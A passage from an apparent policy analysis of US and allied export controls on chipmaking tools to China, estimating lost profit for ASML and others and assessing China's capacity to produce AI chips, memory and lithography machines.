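ASML's later results also suggest that much of the demand is lasting. ASML (2025) expected in October 2025 that its Chinese sales would fall significantly in 2026 after two very strong years, but the decline now looks modest. ASML's finance chief Roger Dassen said in July that the extra Chinese demand came mainly from makers of logic chips for the domestic market. *ASML calls US restrictions on DUV sales to China counterproductive*, an article in the state-run Global Times (Zhang, 2026), reports that chief executive Christophe Fouquet expects the construction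 of Chinese fabs to support demand in 2027 and beyond. However, Congress was debating the MATCH Act for most of 2026, which again gave Chinese fabs a reason to buy early.

Part of the lasting demand would disappear even without controls. In 2019, when no significant US control applied to it, the Chinese memory maker YMTC assigned more than 800 staff from its own ranks and its suppliers' to work on removing American equipment from its production. A fair estimate of the cost of controls should exclude sales that Chinese toolmakers would have taken anyway.

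### A formula for lost profit

A simple formula separates the questions on which estimates differ:

profit lost = Chinese sales × share blocked × share not replaced × gross margin

Chinese sales are what the firm would sell in China in a year without the new controls. The share blocked depends on how broad the rules are and how strictly officials apply them. The share not replaced is the fraction of blocked sales for which the firm finds no other customer. Gross margin converts lost revenue into lost profit, since a firm that doesn't build a machine saves the cost of the parts.

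For ASML in 2026, Chinese sales are about €8.9 billion and the gross margin about 56%. The shares in the table are assumptions.

| | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of Chinese sales blocked | 30% | 60% | 100% |
| Share of blocked sales not replaced | 20% | 50% | 100% |
| Sales lost per year | €0.5 billion | €2.7 billion | €8.9 billion |
| Gross profit lost per year | €0.3 billion | €1.5 billion | €5.0 billion |
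| Cut in research if it fell in step with sales | €0.06 billion | €0.3 billion | €1.0 billion |

In the low case, governments deny immersion scanners and servicing only to fabs known to make advanced chips, and customers elsewhere buy most of the machines those fabs would have bought.

The middle case is closer to a countrywide presumption of denial for immersion scanners that also covers servicing. ASML expects to ship about 130 of these scanners in 2026. If a third went to China at close to $90 million each, they would bring in about €3.4 billion. If repairs and upgrades make up a quarter of ASML's Chinese sales, as they did of its total sales in 2025, they would add another €2.2 billion. Together, the scanners and servicing would account for a little over 60% of ASML's Chinese sales.

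The high case is a ceiling because it assumes that ASML sells nothing in China, including older dry scanners not specifically targeted by any current proposal, and finds no other buyers for what it would have sold there. IO+'s figure of up to $9 billion in lost sales from the MATCH Act is not far below this ceiling, so it should not be read as the likely result.

Lost profit grows faster than the share of sales blocked, because broader rules also leave the firm fewer replacement customers. From the low case to the middle one, the share blocked doubles and the lost profit rises fivefold. When the US restricts named companies, a toolmaker can often sell to another Chinese fab instead. The Select Committee suspects that Lam did this between 2023 and 2024, when its sales may have moved from listed companies to newer ones not yet listed. Under a countrywide rule, the toolmaker would have to find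 a customer in another country.

The formula leaves out costs that continue when output falls, such as a factory's rent and much of its payroll, so in the first year ASML would lose more than the gross margin implies. Over the five years that the MATCH Act would last, the loss in the middle case adds up to about €7.5 billion. If Chinese rivals would have taken a tenth of ASML's remaining Chinese business each year anyway, the loss due to the Act falls to about €6.1 billion.

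### Who else would buy the machines

Khan expected other customers to buy the tools denied to China, and toolmakers' executives have told investors much the same. Peter Wennink, then ASML's chief executive, said that if China were excluded, the fabs would be built elsewhere after perhaps "a temporary hiccup". KLA's chief executive, Rick Wallace, said that customers who decided against investing in China would invest where they could. In July 2024 Dassen told analysts that ASML forecast its sales from global wafer demand and had no "specific China element" in its models. These remarks are somewhat credible because they contradict the industry's lobbying position, though executives also have reason to reassure shareholders.

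The AI boom has made it much easier for ASML to replace lost Chinese sales, because refusing a Chinese order now mostly means that another customer gets a machine sooner. Gore-Langton (2026) reports in *ASML posts record quarter as AI demand outpaces expansion plans* that customers keep raising their forecasts of how many machines they will need. ASML plans to make 30% more immersion scanners in 2027 and is considering another 30% in 2028, but Huxiu reports that management still does not expect to satisfy demand in either year. Customers have also paid more in advance, and ASML's long-term liabilities for goods it has yet to deliver rose from €3.4 billion to €9.3 billion between January and September.

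This works only if the other customers want the same machine. ASML sells its newest immersion scanners to leading fabs in Taiwan and South Korea, but a Chinese fab making 28-nanometre chips may have ordered an older model. Demand for mature-chip equipment outside China was weak in 2025, according to ASML's annual report. CSIS explains that many foreign chipmakers hesitate to build mature fabs because they fear that Chinese overproduction will push down prices. If China could no longer equip such fabs, that fear would ease and firms elsewhere might build their own, but construction takes years.

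American and Japanese makers of etching and deposition tools are therefore likely to replace a smaller share of lost sales than ASML is. Fabs use many of these tools for both mature and advanced chips, so a broad Chinese ban would take away mature-chip orders that the toolmakers have no obvious way to replace elsewhere. These firms also compete with one another, and none has a product as hard to replace as an EUV machine. If AI investment slowed, ASML too would have fewer customers waiting, and its position would move towards the middle or high case.

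### Lost repairs and upgrades

Toolmakers would find it harder to replace income from blocked repairs than from blocked sales. ASML can sell a new scanner to a customer in Taiwan instead of Shanghai, but no customer elsewhere will pay for parts for a scanner already installed in Shanghai. ASML could recover part of the lost income while demand is high by moving some of its roughly 10,000 customer support staff to other fabs.

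ASML earned €8.2 billion from servicing and upgrades in 2025, and €3.3 billion in the third quarter of 2026. Huxiu attributes the company's higher margin that quarter to this business, which it describes as more profitable than selling machines. In the 2025 accounts, however, the gross margin was 51% on servicing and upgrades and 53% on machines. Upgrades probably explain the third-quarter improvement, since many are largely software, which costs little to install and quickly raises a machine's output.

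If ASML lost all of the €2.2 billion in Chinese servicing income assumed above and replaced none of it, its profit would fall by about €1.1 billion a year at a 51% margin. That is probably an overestimate, because much of the growth in ASML's servicing income comes from EUV machines, and China has none. Even so, a ban on servicing could cost ASML nearly as much as a ban on new immersion scanners, because it could sell most of those scanners elsewhere. This helps explain why servicing has been such a difficult part of the talks between Washington and The Hague.

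### Whether lost sales would starve research

Toolmakers' main argument against broad controls is that Chinese revenue pays for research. They say a firm that loses this revenue will develop new machines more slowly, while Chinese rivals will invest the money that China's fabs no longer spend abroad. Reinsch uses the same reasoning to warn that controls ultimately weaken American technological leadership.

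ASML spent €4.7 billion on research in 2025, or 14.4% of sales, and a new generation of lithography machine takes a decade or more to pay off. If ASML cut research spending in proportion to lost Chinese sales, the cut would be about 1% in the low case, 6% in the middle case and 20% in the high case. A lasting cut of 20% could plausibly delay new machines.

But ASML's research spending has not followed its sales closely. In 2025 sales grew by 15.6% and research spending by 9.2%. In 2026 sales should grow by more than a third, yet the company expected to spend about €1.2 billion on research in each of the first and third quarters. That implies roughly €4.8 billion for the year, so some €12 billion of extra revenue would add very little to research. A shortage of trained engineers is probably one reason, since ASML says they are hard to find outside the industry. Losing €3 billion of sales therefore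 need not reduce its research spending much.

ASML could also protect research by paying its shareholders less. It returned €8.5 billion to them in 2025, including €5.9 billion in share buybacks. Stopping the buybacks would cover even the €5 billion loss in the high case. Managers might choose to cut research instead, but they would not be forced to. A smaller toolmaker with lower margins, or one that relied on China for 40% of its revenue when orders elsewhere were weak, would find it harder to protect research.

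CSIS responds to the industry with a thought experiment in which the United States sells nuclear submarines to China. American shipyards would earn more, and China might for a time spend less on its own yards, yet nobody would expect the American lead to grow, because Chinese engineers would take the submarines apart and copy them. The example shows that sales revenue alone cannot settle whether exports help the American lead. However, the benefits of sales may compare differently with the harm from copying for chipmaking tools, since suppliers earn a large share of their revenue in China and a Chinese fab can own a scanner for years without learning to build one.

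CSIS's sales data are more useful, but they cover only a period of narrow controls. From 2016 to 2024, the three largest American toolmakers' revenue grew faster in China than in the rest of the world every year, and ASML and the leading Japanese firms also did better in China. The controls plainly did not deprive these firms of revenue, but they left most of the Chinese market open and encouraged fabs to stock up before the next round. The data are therefore poor evidence about a rule that would stop most sales. The AI-driven demand of 2026 is the stronger reply to the industry.

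The industry has a better argument about future competition. Dassen told reporters in October 2026 that the MATCH Act would speed up China's development of rival machines, according to Zhang. The same week, Caixin's *光刻机巨头ASML三季度营收创新高 开始接洽2030年订单* (2026) reported that Fouquet saw no competitive threat from Chinese lithography firms because they had made little progress and lacked motivation. The remarks are compatible, because a ban would give Chinese fabs the motive they now lack. If the ban led to a capable Chinese competitor in the 2030s, ASML could also lose sales in other countries, a cost the formula leaves out.

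Investors seem to take this possibility seriously. In late July 2026 a rumour of a Chinese breakthrough in DUV lithography sent shares in ASML, Applied Materials and other toolmakers down about 7% during trading. At ASML's October value of some $630 billion, a 7% fall would be about $44 billion, many times a year's lost profit even in the high case. But share prices are a noisy measure of what a new control costs a firm. ASML's shares fell 3.9% on the day it reported record results in October, almost exactly in line with an index of American-listed chip companies. An estimate based on share prices has to remove such market-wide movements, and even then it measures only investors' expectations, which may be wrong.

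### Losses outside the toolmakers' accounts

A toolmaker's profit is only part of what its home economy earns from a sale. In the high case, ASML would also stop spending about €3.9 billion a year on making and servicing products for China. Much of this money goes to its workers and its roughly 900 parts suppliers. Governments would also lose about €0.85 billion a year in tax in the high case and €0.25 billion in the middle case, if ASML's tax rate stays near 17%. The Netherlands and Germany would bear most of these losses, while all the allies would share the security benefit.

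A country can also lose jobs when its firms keep their sales. CSIS compared the three largest American toolmakers' sales to China with American tool exports there. Sales were 1.1 times exports in 2016, 1.6 times in 2021 and 3.1 times in 2024, so by then the firms were supplying most of their Chinese customers from factories abroad. Industry sources told CSIS that much of the shift began as a legal way to avoid rules that covered only goods shipped from the United States. KLA and Applied Materials have expanded in Singapore, and Lam has built its largest factory in Malaysia.

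Rules that follow the company or its technology abroad remove this incentive, which is a reason to apply the foreign direct product rule consistently, but they create another one. Some Chinese customers now require both American and foreign toolmakers to keep US citizens out of the supply chain and to ship from outside the United States. CSIS concludes that half measures do nearly all the harm of strict controls and bring few of the benefits. This is persuasive for lost factory jobs and for China's efforts to replace foreign tools, but not for lost revenue, since under half measures the five firms still sold China $38 billion of equipment and services in 2024.

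### Samsung, SK Hynix and TSMC

Samsung, SK Hynix and TSMC buy chipmaking tools rather than sell them, and they stand to lose the value of the fabs they own in China. A toolmaker can redirect a machine to another buyer before shipping it, but moving a working fab to another country means dismantling it and losing months or years of production.

The damage from a freeze on upgrades builds up slowly. A hypothetical memory fab sells a unit of storage for $100 and spends $60 to make it. Competitors install better tools each year, and the market price falls by 15% a year.

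| Year | Market price | Cost in the frozen fab | Profit per unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $100 | $60 | $40 |
| 2 | $85 | $60 | $25 |
| 3 | $72 | $60 | $12 |
| 4 | $61 | $60 | $1 |
| 5 | $52 | $60 | –$8 |

If the fab can still buy spare parts, it keeps running, but by the fifth year its owner would do better to close it. Without parts, it may stop much sooner. A licence that covers maintenance but not upgrades therefore only delays the loss.

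Memory prices rise as well as fall, and in 2026 they have been high. Fouquet cited the prices of ordinary and high-bandwidth memory as a sign that the world needs more supply. Even an ageing fab can make good money at such prices, and the Korean firms can afford losses better than before. Samsung's operating profit in the third quarter of 2026 was 107.4 trillion won, nearly nine times higher than a year earlier, according to Huxiu. But closing a working memory fab during a shortage would also do more harm to everyone else, because phone and computer makers would have to compete for the remaining supply.

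TSMC's Nanjing fab makes older generations of chips than its leading fabs in Taiwan, so losing it would hurt TSMC less than losing the Xi'an, Wuxi and Dalian fabs would hurt the Korean firms. TSMC took in about $46.7 billion in the third quarter of 2026, mostly because of demand for AI chips that it does not make in China.

These firms could even gain from a ban on selling tools to Chinese companies. Samsung and SK Hynix compete with CXMT and YMTC in memory, and TSMC competes with SMIC for foundry orders. Taiwan and South Korea each provided nearly a third of ASML's sales in the third quarter of 2026, so their chipmakers would probably buy many of the machines that Chinese fabs no longer could. The South Korean government therefore has reason to accept strict controls on Chinese-owned fabs, as long as the annual licences for Korean-owned fabs in China continue. Toolmakers benefit from those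 licences too, because their Chinese revenue includes sales to these fabs.

### Chinese retaliation

China can respond to controls by withholding materials, restricting foreign firms or buying less from them, and it has already done some of this. In May 2023 it barred operators of critical infrastructure from buying chips from Micron, the American memory maker. That August it began requiring export licences for gallium and germanium, of which it is the main producer. The two metals are used in specialised chips, fibre optics and infrared lenses. In December 2024, a day after the United States widened its controls on chipmaking tools, China banned exports of both metals to American buyers. It suspended that ban in late 2025 during a trade truce with the United States.

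Rare earths matter more to toolmakers, and ASML's machines need them for their magnets. China suspended its 2025 restrictions before they seriously harmed ASML, but a shortage could cause losses out of proportion to the price of the material, because a missing magnet can hold up a machine worth $200 million. ASML expects to sell about €44.5 billion of goods and services in 2026, or about €120 million a day. A shortage that stopped all its deliveries for ten weeks would delay about as much revenue as it earns in China in a year.

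Most of that revenue would only be delayed, since ASML has no rival in EUV and customers would wait. The delay would still hurt those customers, because fabs in Taiwan, South Korea and the United States would open later. It would also hurt China, which needs ASML's scanners and spare parts for as long as it can buy them. A rare-earth embargo is therefore a more credible reply to a total ban on tools than to a narrow one, because China would no longer have that reason to keep ASML supplied once it had lost access to the company's products.

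The Chinese government can also reduce purchases directly. State-owned companies provided 69% of the five toolmakers' Chinese revenue in 2024, according to the Select Committee, and officials could tell these companies to delay orders or switch to Chinese suppliers. So toolmakers face some risk of losing Chinese sales whatever their own governments do. But Chinese fabs still depend on foreign machines for many steps, so a boycott would hurt China except where a domestic tool works nearly as well.

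Chinese retaliation may fall on industries outside chipmaking, as Toyota feared in 2024 and other carmakers experienced during the Nexperia dispute. This complicates bargaining between allies, because the Japanese government has to consider the risk to a much larger car industry as well as Tokyo Electron's lost orders, while the American security officials asking for stricter rules do not bear those losses. A shared stockpile of critical materials, or a promise to supply an ally that China singles out, would address this problem more directly than payments to toolmakers.

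### Subsidies, compensation and equal rules

Governments could pay toolmakers for lost profits, support their research or make sure that competitors lose the same sales. Compensation is the most direct remedy and the hardest to defend. ASML made a net profit of €5 billion in the third quarter of 2026, and few taxpayers would want to subsidize a company that profitable. Officials would also have to estimate how much of the blocked sales the firm had failed to replace, which depends on what would have happened without the controls. The firm knows far more about this than officials do and would gain by exaggerating its losses. It would also have less reason to look for other customers if it expected full compensation.

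A limited scheme could avoid some of these problems. Governments could pay only when a firm's total sales fell below a set level after new controls, so that no firm was paid during a boom. They could also reserve help for component makers, which may depend on a few products and lack ASML's cash. The American government would have a reason to contribute if it wanted the Dutch or Japanese to adopt stricter controls than they would choose on their own.

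Funding research would cost governments less than replacing lost profit, because it covers only the spending that matters for future machines. In the middle case, offsetting a proportional fall in ASML's research would cost about €0.3 billion a year, compared with €1.5 billion to replace its lost profit. But ASML might have paid for the research anyway. Money for training engineers, or for shared laboratories that smaller suppliers can use, is less likely to replace private spending. The Select Committee recommends support for American and allied toolmakers, including help to train and attract skilled workers, but does not propose a sum.

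Applying the same export rules in all allied countries requires no subsidy, and American toolmakers have pressed for this since 2022. Equal rules would prevent losses like Lam's when it must refuse an order that Tokyo Electron is allowed to fill. They would help ASML less, because its only competitor in immersion scanners is Nikon and it has none in EUV. If the allies all banned the same tools, American firms would gain some protection from competitors, but ASML and Tokyo Electron would lose sales they now make. The Dutch and Japanese governments would therefore have grounds to ask for something in return.

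The Select Committee also wants to reserve markets outside China for allied toolmakers. It would bar fabs anywhere from combining American or allied tools with Chinese ones, and would put tariffs on Chinese tools while exempting allied ones. These measures would bring few new orders soon, because Chinese firms supplied only 3.2% of the world's chipmaking equipment in 2023, most of it presumably at home, but they could matter more if Chinese toolmakers began to compete abroad. The tariff exemption would help allied firms sooner. In October 2025 ASML did not yet know whether an American investigation of chip and equipment imports would lead to higher tariffs on its machines, which would have reduced its earnings in the United States, the market most likely to replace China.

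## What the controls have done to Chinese chip production

Chinese fabs make far fewer advanced chips than China's AI developers want to buy. In 2026 the scarcest input is probably high-bandwidth memory rather than the logic dies that do the computing. Refusing to sell China more lithography machines would therefore have little effect on its AI chip output at first. The effect would be larger towards 2030, when memory should be easier to get and Chinese chipmakers hope to expand beyond what their current machines can produce.

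### Wafers and yield

How many usable dies a fab can make depends on the number of advanced wafers it processes each month and on yield, the share of dies that work. The number of AI processors a country gets also depends on memory and packaging. Because Huawei's processors are weaker than Nvidia's, researchers convert both into the number of H100s with the same arithmetic speed.

Estimates of China's advanced wafer volumes differ by a factor of two or more. The research firm SemiAnalysis expected SMIC to be able to process 45,000 wafers a month at 7 nanometres and below by the end of 2025, 60,000 in 2026 and 80,000 in 2027, and called its estimate conservative. Nikkei Asia's *China aims for fivefold increase in advanced chip output* cites people who put national output below 20,000 wafers, presumably per month, with a goal of 100,000 within one or two years. Part of the gap may arise because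 SemiAnalysis estimated capacity and Nikkei's sources described output, which lags capacity while staff learn to run a new line.

SMIC's accounts do not show clearly what the controls have done to Chinese chip production. The company used 93.7% of its capacity in the second quarter of 2026 (James, 2026, *SMIC posts record $3B quarter and hikes wafer prices*). Its revenue reached a record $3.19 billion in the third quarter, according to the state-run Global Times (Ma, 2026, *SMIC's Q3 net profit more than doubles*). But the co-chief executive credited that growth partly to power-management, specialty memory and controller chips, which fabs can make on older processes.

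Yield falls quickly as dies get larger, because a larger die is more likely to contain a defect. Epoch AI uses a standard formula in which yield declines exponentially with area. If 70% of Huawei's 137-square-millimetre phone chips work, then at the same defect density about 35% of 400-square-millimetre dies would work, and only 18% of 665-square-millimetre ones. Huawei's 2025 AI processor, the Ascend 910C, has two dies of about 665 square millimetres each, and its 2026 model, the Ascend 950, has two of about 400. A wafer would provide enough working dies for roughly 25 Ascend 950s, compared with seven 910Cs.

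Reports on large dies are consistent with low yields. TechInsights' *Can China even build data center AI chips?* (2026) concluded in March that SMIC's newest process, N+3, worked for phone chips but would yield too few large AI dies. The same firm's *The $100 Billion Question* examines smaller dies and advanced packaging as a way to get reasonable yields. Tom's Hardware reports that only about one in five of the dies SMIC makes for Cambricon, another Chinese AI chip designer, meet their targets. By comparison, over 60% of dies worked in test runs of TSMC's much more advanced 2-nanometre process.

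Even with poor yields, Huawei's AI processors need fewer wafers than these totals might suggest. At 25 processors per wafer, 1.5 million Ascend 950s would need about 5,000 wafers a month, or about 9,000 if four in five dies failed. Yet Liang and Li (2026), in *China's AI chip race leaves 15 chipmakers chasing SMIC's 7nm capacity*, consider SMIC's limited capacity a more immediate constraint on Chinese AI chips than design ability. Other products and firms compete for the same wafers, including Huawei's phone chips, which take about 2,700 wafers a month for every 10 million phones. Government officials help decide which designers get capacity, and Huawei gets priority, so a smaller designer may run short of wafers while Huawei runs short of memory.

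### How many AI chips Huawei makes

In *China's AI Chip Deficit*, McGuire collected the estimates available at the end of 2025 and built two scenarios from them. Epoch AI later made its estimate by working out how many processors Huawei could supply with memory.

| Estimate | Huawei AI chips, 2025 | 2026 | 2027 | Computing capacity compared with Nvidia's output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US Commerce Department (all Chinese firms) | 200,000 | – | – | – |
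| SemiAnalysis, cited by McGuire | 200,000–300,000 | – | – | – |
| McGuire, median | 400,000 | 1 million | 2 million | Under 3%, falling to 1% by 2027 |
| McGuire, high | 800,000 | 2 million | 4 million | 5%, falling to 2% by 2027 |
| Epoch AI | 800,000 | 1.5 million | – | Just under 4% in 2026, 6% at most |

Estimates of Huawei's chip numbers for 2025 vary fourfold, but all put it far behind Nvidia. Epoch AI expects Nvidia to ship 5.9 million chips in 2026, equivalent to 23 million H100s, and Huawei to ship 1.5 million, equivalent to 880,000 H100s. This comparison leaves out software, which probably widens the gap in practice. DeepSeek tried to train a model on Huawei's chips but went back to Nvidia after engineers from both companies could not complete a training run.

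Huawei's widely reported target for 2026 is 1.6 million dies, not processors, and IEEE ComSoc notes that this includes dies already in Huawei's inventory. An Ascend 910C or 950 contains two dies, so 1.6 million would be enough for 800,000 processors.

The 2025 figures are also a poor measure of what Chinese fabs can do, because most of that year's processors used dies made by TSMC. McGuire notes that the Ascend 950 has less arithmetic power than its predecessor, the 910C, which may mean that Huawei is struggling to replace TSMC. The stock of TSMC dies is running out, and 2026 is the first year in which Huawei's output depends mainly on SMIC. Huawei was confident enough to bring its next training chip forward by three quarters, but *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again* (Peddie, 2026) reports that the company admitted in September that supply could not keep up.

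### Memory as the tighter limit

Epoch AI estimates that only about a sixth of Huawei's 2026 processors will use Chinese HBM. It expects half to use a slower kind of memory, probably from CXMT. Another 430,000 will use foreign HBM that Chinese firms stockpiled before the US controls of December 2024 or smuggled in 2025, and 80,000 will use HBM smuggled in 2026. The smuggling figures are speculative because Epoch AI inferred them from unusual revenue growth at two distributors of Samsung products.

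The stockpile should run out in 2026, which would leave Huawei with smuggled memory and what CXMT and a smaller firm, XMC, can make. CXMT devoted about 5,000 wafers a month to HBM at the end of 2025, and SemiAnalysis expects that to reach 30,000 by the end of 2026 and 100,000 by the end of 2028. Even so, Epoch AI estimates that with only Chinese HBM, Huawei would produce about 1% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2028, or 5% at the top of the uncertainty range.

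The memory gap should narrow faster than the computing gap. Nvidia has about 73 times as much usable high-bandwidth memory in 2026 as Huawei could get from Chinese suppliers, but would have 11 times as much in 2028. By then Nvidia would get nine times as much computing power as Huawei from each gigabyte, up from almost three times in 2026. Huawei's main problem would shift from how many processors it can make to how good they are, which depends more on SMIC's manufacturing process and therefore on lithography.

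CXMT needs EUV less to match its Korean rivals than SMIC does to match TSMC. Micron made several generations of memory with multi-patterning alone and used EUV for a single layer of the next, according to ChinaTalk's *How Far Can Chinese HBM Go?*. CXMT is also well funded. Its shares rose 466% on their first day of trading in July 2026, Semafor reports, and in September it said it had begun mass production of its fifth generation of DRAM (Ma (2026), in *China's chip push gains momentum*). CEIAS's *Where China's AI chip supply chain stands in 2026* (2026) nevertheless puts CXMT three to four years behind the leading memory makers and SMIC three to five years behind TSMC.

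YMTC's output is a poor measure of China's AI capacity because the company mainly makes flash storage, which is too slow to replace HBM in supplying data to a processor. CSIS judges that earlier US controls reversed some of China's progress in flash memory, but it is unsure how lasting the setback was. YMTC may matter more to AI in future because it already mass-produces chips using hybrid bonding, which directly joins the copper contacts of two stacked layers. Huawei plans to use the technique to stack logic dies in its AI processors from 2030.

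### Making advanced chips without EUV

Engineers describe a dense pattern by its pitch, the distance from one line to the next. A single exposure on an immersion machine can print a pitch of about 80 nanometres. To get a finer pitch, a fab can print lines at twice the pitch it wants and coat them with a thin film. It then etches the film away everywhere except on the sides of the lines, and removes the lines. The remaining film forms two thinner lines for each original one. Repeating the process produces four.

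SMIC seems to use multiple patterning extensively. STEEL Team, Ahmad and Wagner (2026), in *Is SMIC N+3's Metal Pitch Smaller than Intel 18A's?*, cut open Huawei's Kirin 9030 phone processor and measured its layers under an electron microscope. The finest wires have a pitch of 32.5 nanometres, consistent with quadruple patterning, and the two layers above them have pitches of 38 and 40 nanometres, consistent with double patterning. SMIC fits about 113 million transistors into a square millimetre, slightly more than TSMC does on N6, a process several generations old that needs only double patterning for its finest wires. TSMC's process for Nvidia's newest chips fits about twice as many as SMIC's into the same area.

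The effect of these extra steps can be estimated from figures in AEI's April 2026 report on the lithography loophole. Fedasiuk and Torres say that a 7-nanometre chip goes through more than 80 lithography steps, and that a fab without EUV must do the dozen or so most demanding steps two or four times each. Many of the other steps can run on older, dry machines. The table is based on the assumptions that 30 layers need an immersion machine and that each extra pass ruins 1% of the dies.

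| | 12 critical layers printed once | Printed twice | Printed four times |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immersion passes per wafer | 30 | 42 | 66 |
| Dies that survive the extra passes | 100% | 89% | 70% |
| Scanner time per working die | 1 | 1.6 | 3.2 |

Fedasiuk and Torres estimate that Chinese fabs need 1.5 to 2 times as many immersion scanner hours per wafer as TSMC, within the range of 1.4 to 2.2 times that these assumptions give. The count probably overstates scanner time for SMIC's finest layers, because when a fab uses film to multiply lines, deposition and etching tools do most of the additional work. The fab still needs further exposures to cut the lines to length. Multi-patterning thus lets a Chinese fab replace some of the lithography it cannot buy with the kinds of tools that Chinese firms make best.

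Yield affects cost more than the extra processing does. Fedasiuk and Torres cite an estimate that SMIC's 5-nanometre process costs 40 to 50% more than TSMC's and yields as little as 20%. If the cost figure is per wafer and TSMC's yield on the same die is 60%, a 20% yield makes each working die cost SMIC more than four times as much as it costs TSMC. Huawei's customers may not pay that difference. Epoch AI assumes that the better version of Huawei's Ascend 950 sells for about $20,000, half the price of Nvidia's B300. At those prices, a dollar buys 3.4 times as much arithmetic on Nvidia's chip as on Huawei's, but about the same memory bandwidth, which often limits how fast a model runs.

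SMIC's next steps will be harder. STEEL Team and colleagues expect its next process to require quadruple patterning on at least one more layer. That process could match the density TSMC reached with its 5-nanometre process in 2020, but at a higher cost and with less room for error. TSMC aims to have a 1.6-nanometre process in production by 2028.

### How much the machines in China could print

Fedasiuk and Torres estimate that Chinese firms bought close to 90 immersion machines in 2024, for $5 billion to $7 billion. A machine that printed 275 wafers an hour without stopping would complete 2.4 million passes a year. On that basis, they calculate that one year's purchases could support several million 7-nanometre wafers, far more than Huawei needed for all the AI chips it shipped in 2025.

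Their figure is an upper limit, because machines stop for maintenance and wait for wafers, and fabs use many of them for mature chips or memory. Estimating how many machines a given output requires is more useful. The next table does this using the 42 to 66 passes per wafer from the example above, assuming that each machine achieves half its theoretical rate.

| Advanced logic wafers per month | Where the figure comes from | Immersion machines needed |
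|---|---|---|
| 20,000 | Upper limit on current output, from Nikkei's sources | 8–13 |
| 45,000 | SemiAnalysis's estimate for SMIC, end of 2025 | 19–30 |
| 100,000 | Chinese goal for the next one to two years | 42–66 |
| 600,000 | The same goal plus a further 500,000 by 2030 | About 250–400 |

*Lithography War* (@lithos_graphein, 2026), by a pseudonymous author who claims 30 years' experience in lithography, reports that China has about 350 immersion machines operating. If that is right, fewer than a tenth of them could print all the advanced wafers SMIC makes today. If sales ended immediately, China would still have enough machines for the 100,000-wafer goal, provided the government could move them from other work and enough of them were precise models.

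The 2030 goal, by contrast, would take roughly as many machines as China now has for all purposes. Memory makers will also need more machines. In Epoch AI's optimistic scenario for 2030, China devotes 18 times as many wafers to HBM as at the end of 2026. Fedasiuk and Torres are right that continued sales would let China expand a great deal, but only late in the decade, and only if Chinese firms had also solved their problems with yield and memory.

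### Machines without parts and service

An immersion machine needs regular maintenance because its laser wears out, its lenses degrade under ultraviolet light, and its moving stages and sensors drift out of adjustment. Drift matters most for multi-patterning, which depends on precise alignment between passes. Without maintenance, a machine would therefore probably lose the precision needed for 7-nanometre chips well before it stopped printing 28-nanometre ones.

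Nobody knows how quickly immersion machines would stop working without their maker's support, since no large fleet has lost it. Tom's Hardware's *Dutch government to ban ASML from servicing installed wafer tools in China* suggested that machines might become inoperable the year after a ban. Van Gerven (2024), in *ASML faces more restrictions in China*, reported that the Dutch government would let some of ASML's service licences lapse at the end of 2024. Chinese production of advanced chips has grown since then, but ASML kept servicing many of its machines in China, so this growth does not refute the forecast.

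ASML says its refurbishment work has kept about 1,800 machines of its old PAS 5500 series in use. Their owners can buy refurbished parts from ASML, but a Chinese fab under a service ban could not legally do so. Chinese engineers have reportedly upgraded older ASML machines with second-hand parts, and they can presumably replace pumps, filters and electronics more easily than lenses.

Chinese fabs could also take parts from some machines to repair others. If the fleet of 350 shrank by 10% a year, 255 machines would remain after three years, and if it shrank by 30% a year, 120 would remain. Both numbers are well above the 30 or so that SMIC's advanced wafers might need, so a ban on servicing would cut AI chip production mainly by making the remaining machines less precise. If the government reserved the best machines for Huawei, fabs making ordinary chips would suffer first.

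@lithos_graphein opposes a ban because it could help Chinese toolmakers, whereas other opponents think it would not work. Once ASML withdraws, @lithos_graphein argues, these toolmakers would be free to take apart a fleet worth more than $25 billion. They would also gain operating data that even the fabs cannot now see, which they could use to develop a competing machine. Fabs presumably keep outsiders away from this equipment partly because they do not want to lose ASML's help.

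The point about data is the stronger of the two, since engineers learn things from a working machine that they cannot learn from its parts. China could already spare one of its hundreds of machines for study, and it may have done so. Outsiders cannot easily judge how much the data would help. If @lithos_graphein is right, a ban would reduce Chinese output for a few years but shorten the time before China could do without ASML.

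### What Chinese toolmakers can replace

Chinese toolmakers supplied 9.6% of the equipment that fabs in China bought in 2023, according to CSIS, while the investment firm Bernstein estimated about 15%. Yole Group puts the share at 23.2% for 2025. The three sources may define the market differently, but the increase is probably real. CSIS found that nearly all of the Chinese equipment went to mature-node production.

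Multi-patterning gives Naura and AMEC a growing market because it relies heavily on etching and deposition, the steps in which Chinese toolmakers have advanced furthest. They can also test new machines at JHICC, a former memory maker that Nikkei Asia describes as a key site for trying out Chinese tools and materials on a working production line. Fabs that used to refuse to risk their wafers on unproven machines can now wait for JHICC's results.

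Packaging may be the next area of growth. Naura unveiled a hybrid bonding machine in March 2026, and Hwatsing makes the polishing tools that prepare surfaces for bonding. US rules leave most foreign machines for this work uncontrolled, so Chinese firms can still buy them. Besi, a Dutch maker of bonding tools, made 45% of its sales in China in the last quarter of 2025, up from about 27% in the first half of the year. The defence bill before Congress would add advanced bonding tools to the controls.

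Chinese toolmakers have made the least progress in lithography. SMEE announced an immersion machine for 28-nanometre chips in 2023, according to Tom's Hardware's *China bets on DUV as EUV blockade reshapes chipmaking*, and SMIC has tested another from Yuliangsheng, a company with ties to Huawei. Shanghai Aishengna, which supplied the five machines now in fab tests, was founded only in August 2023. It has registered capital of about $1 billion and coordinates limited production, according to *China's DUV shock* (Li, 2026).

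Forecasts of when a Chinese machine will be able to make 7-nanometre chips range from the mid-2030s to 2038. The later date is in the headline of *Shanghai Aishengna named as the maker of China's first domestic immersion DUV* (James, 2026). @lithos_graphein also expects slow progress and gives Nikon as an example, saying that its immersion machines are as good as ASML's but that advanced fabs do not buy them because they have built their processes around ASML's. The example is less convincing for China, whose fabs may not have the option of using ASML machines. CEIAS describes the EUV prototypes as only partly complete and probably far from reliable.

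Controls on design software have had a limited effect. Huawei has released several phone processors since losing access to the leading American programs, using software that it developed or obtained in China. STEEL Team and colleagues also report that the Chinese government has made SMIC license its two newest manufacturing processes to Hua Hong, so controls aimed at SMIC alone will gradually become less effective.

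### Whether controls speed up Chinese self-supply

China was trying to replace foreign chipmaking tools long before the United States began to restrict them. CSIS traces the policy to a 2006 plan for science and technology. An official roadmap from September 2015 called for China to produce immersion lithography machines before 2025 and EUV machines before 2030. The toolmaker Naura received $1.3 billion in state support in 2021, the year before the first broad American controls.

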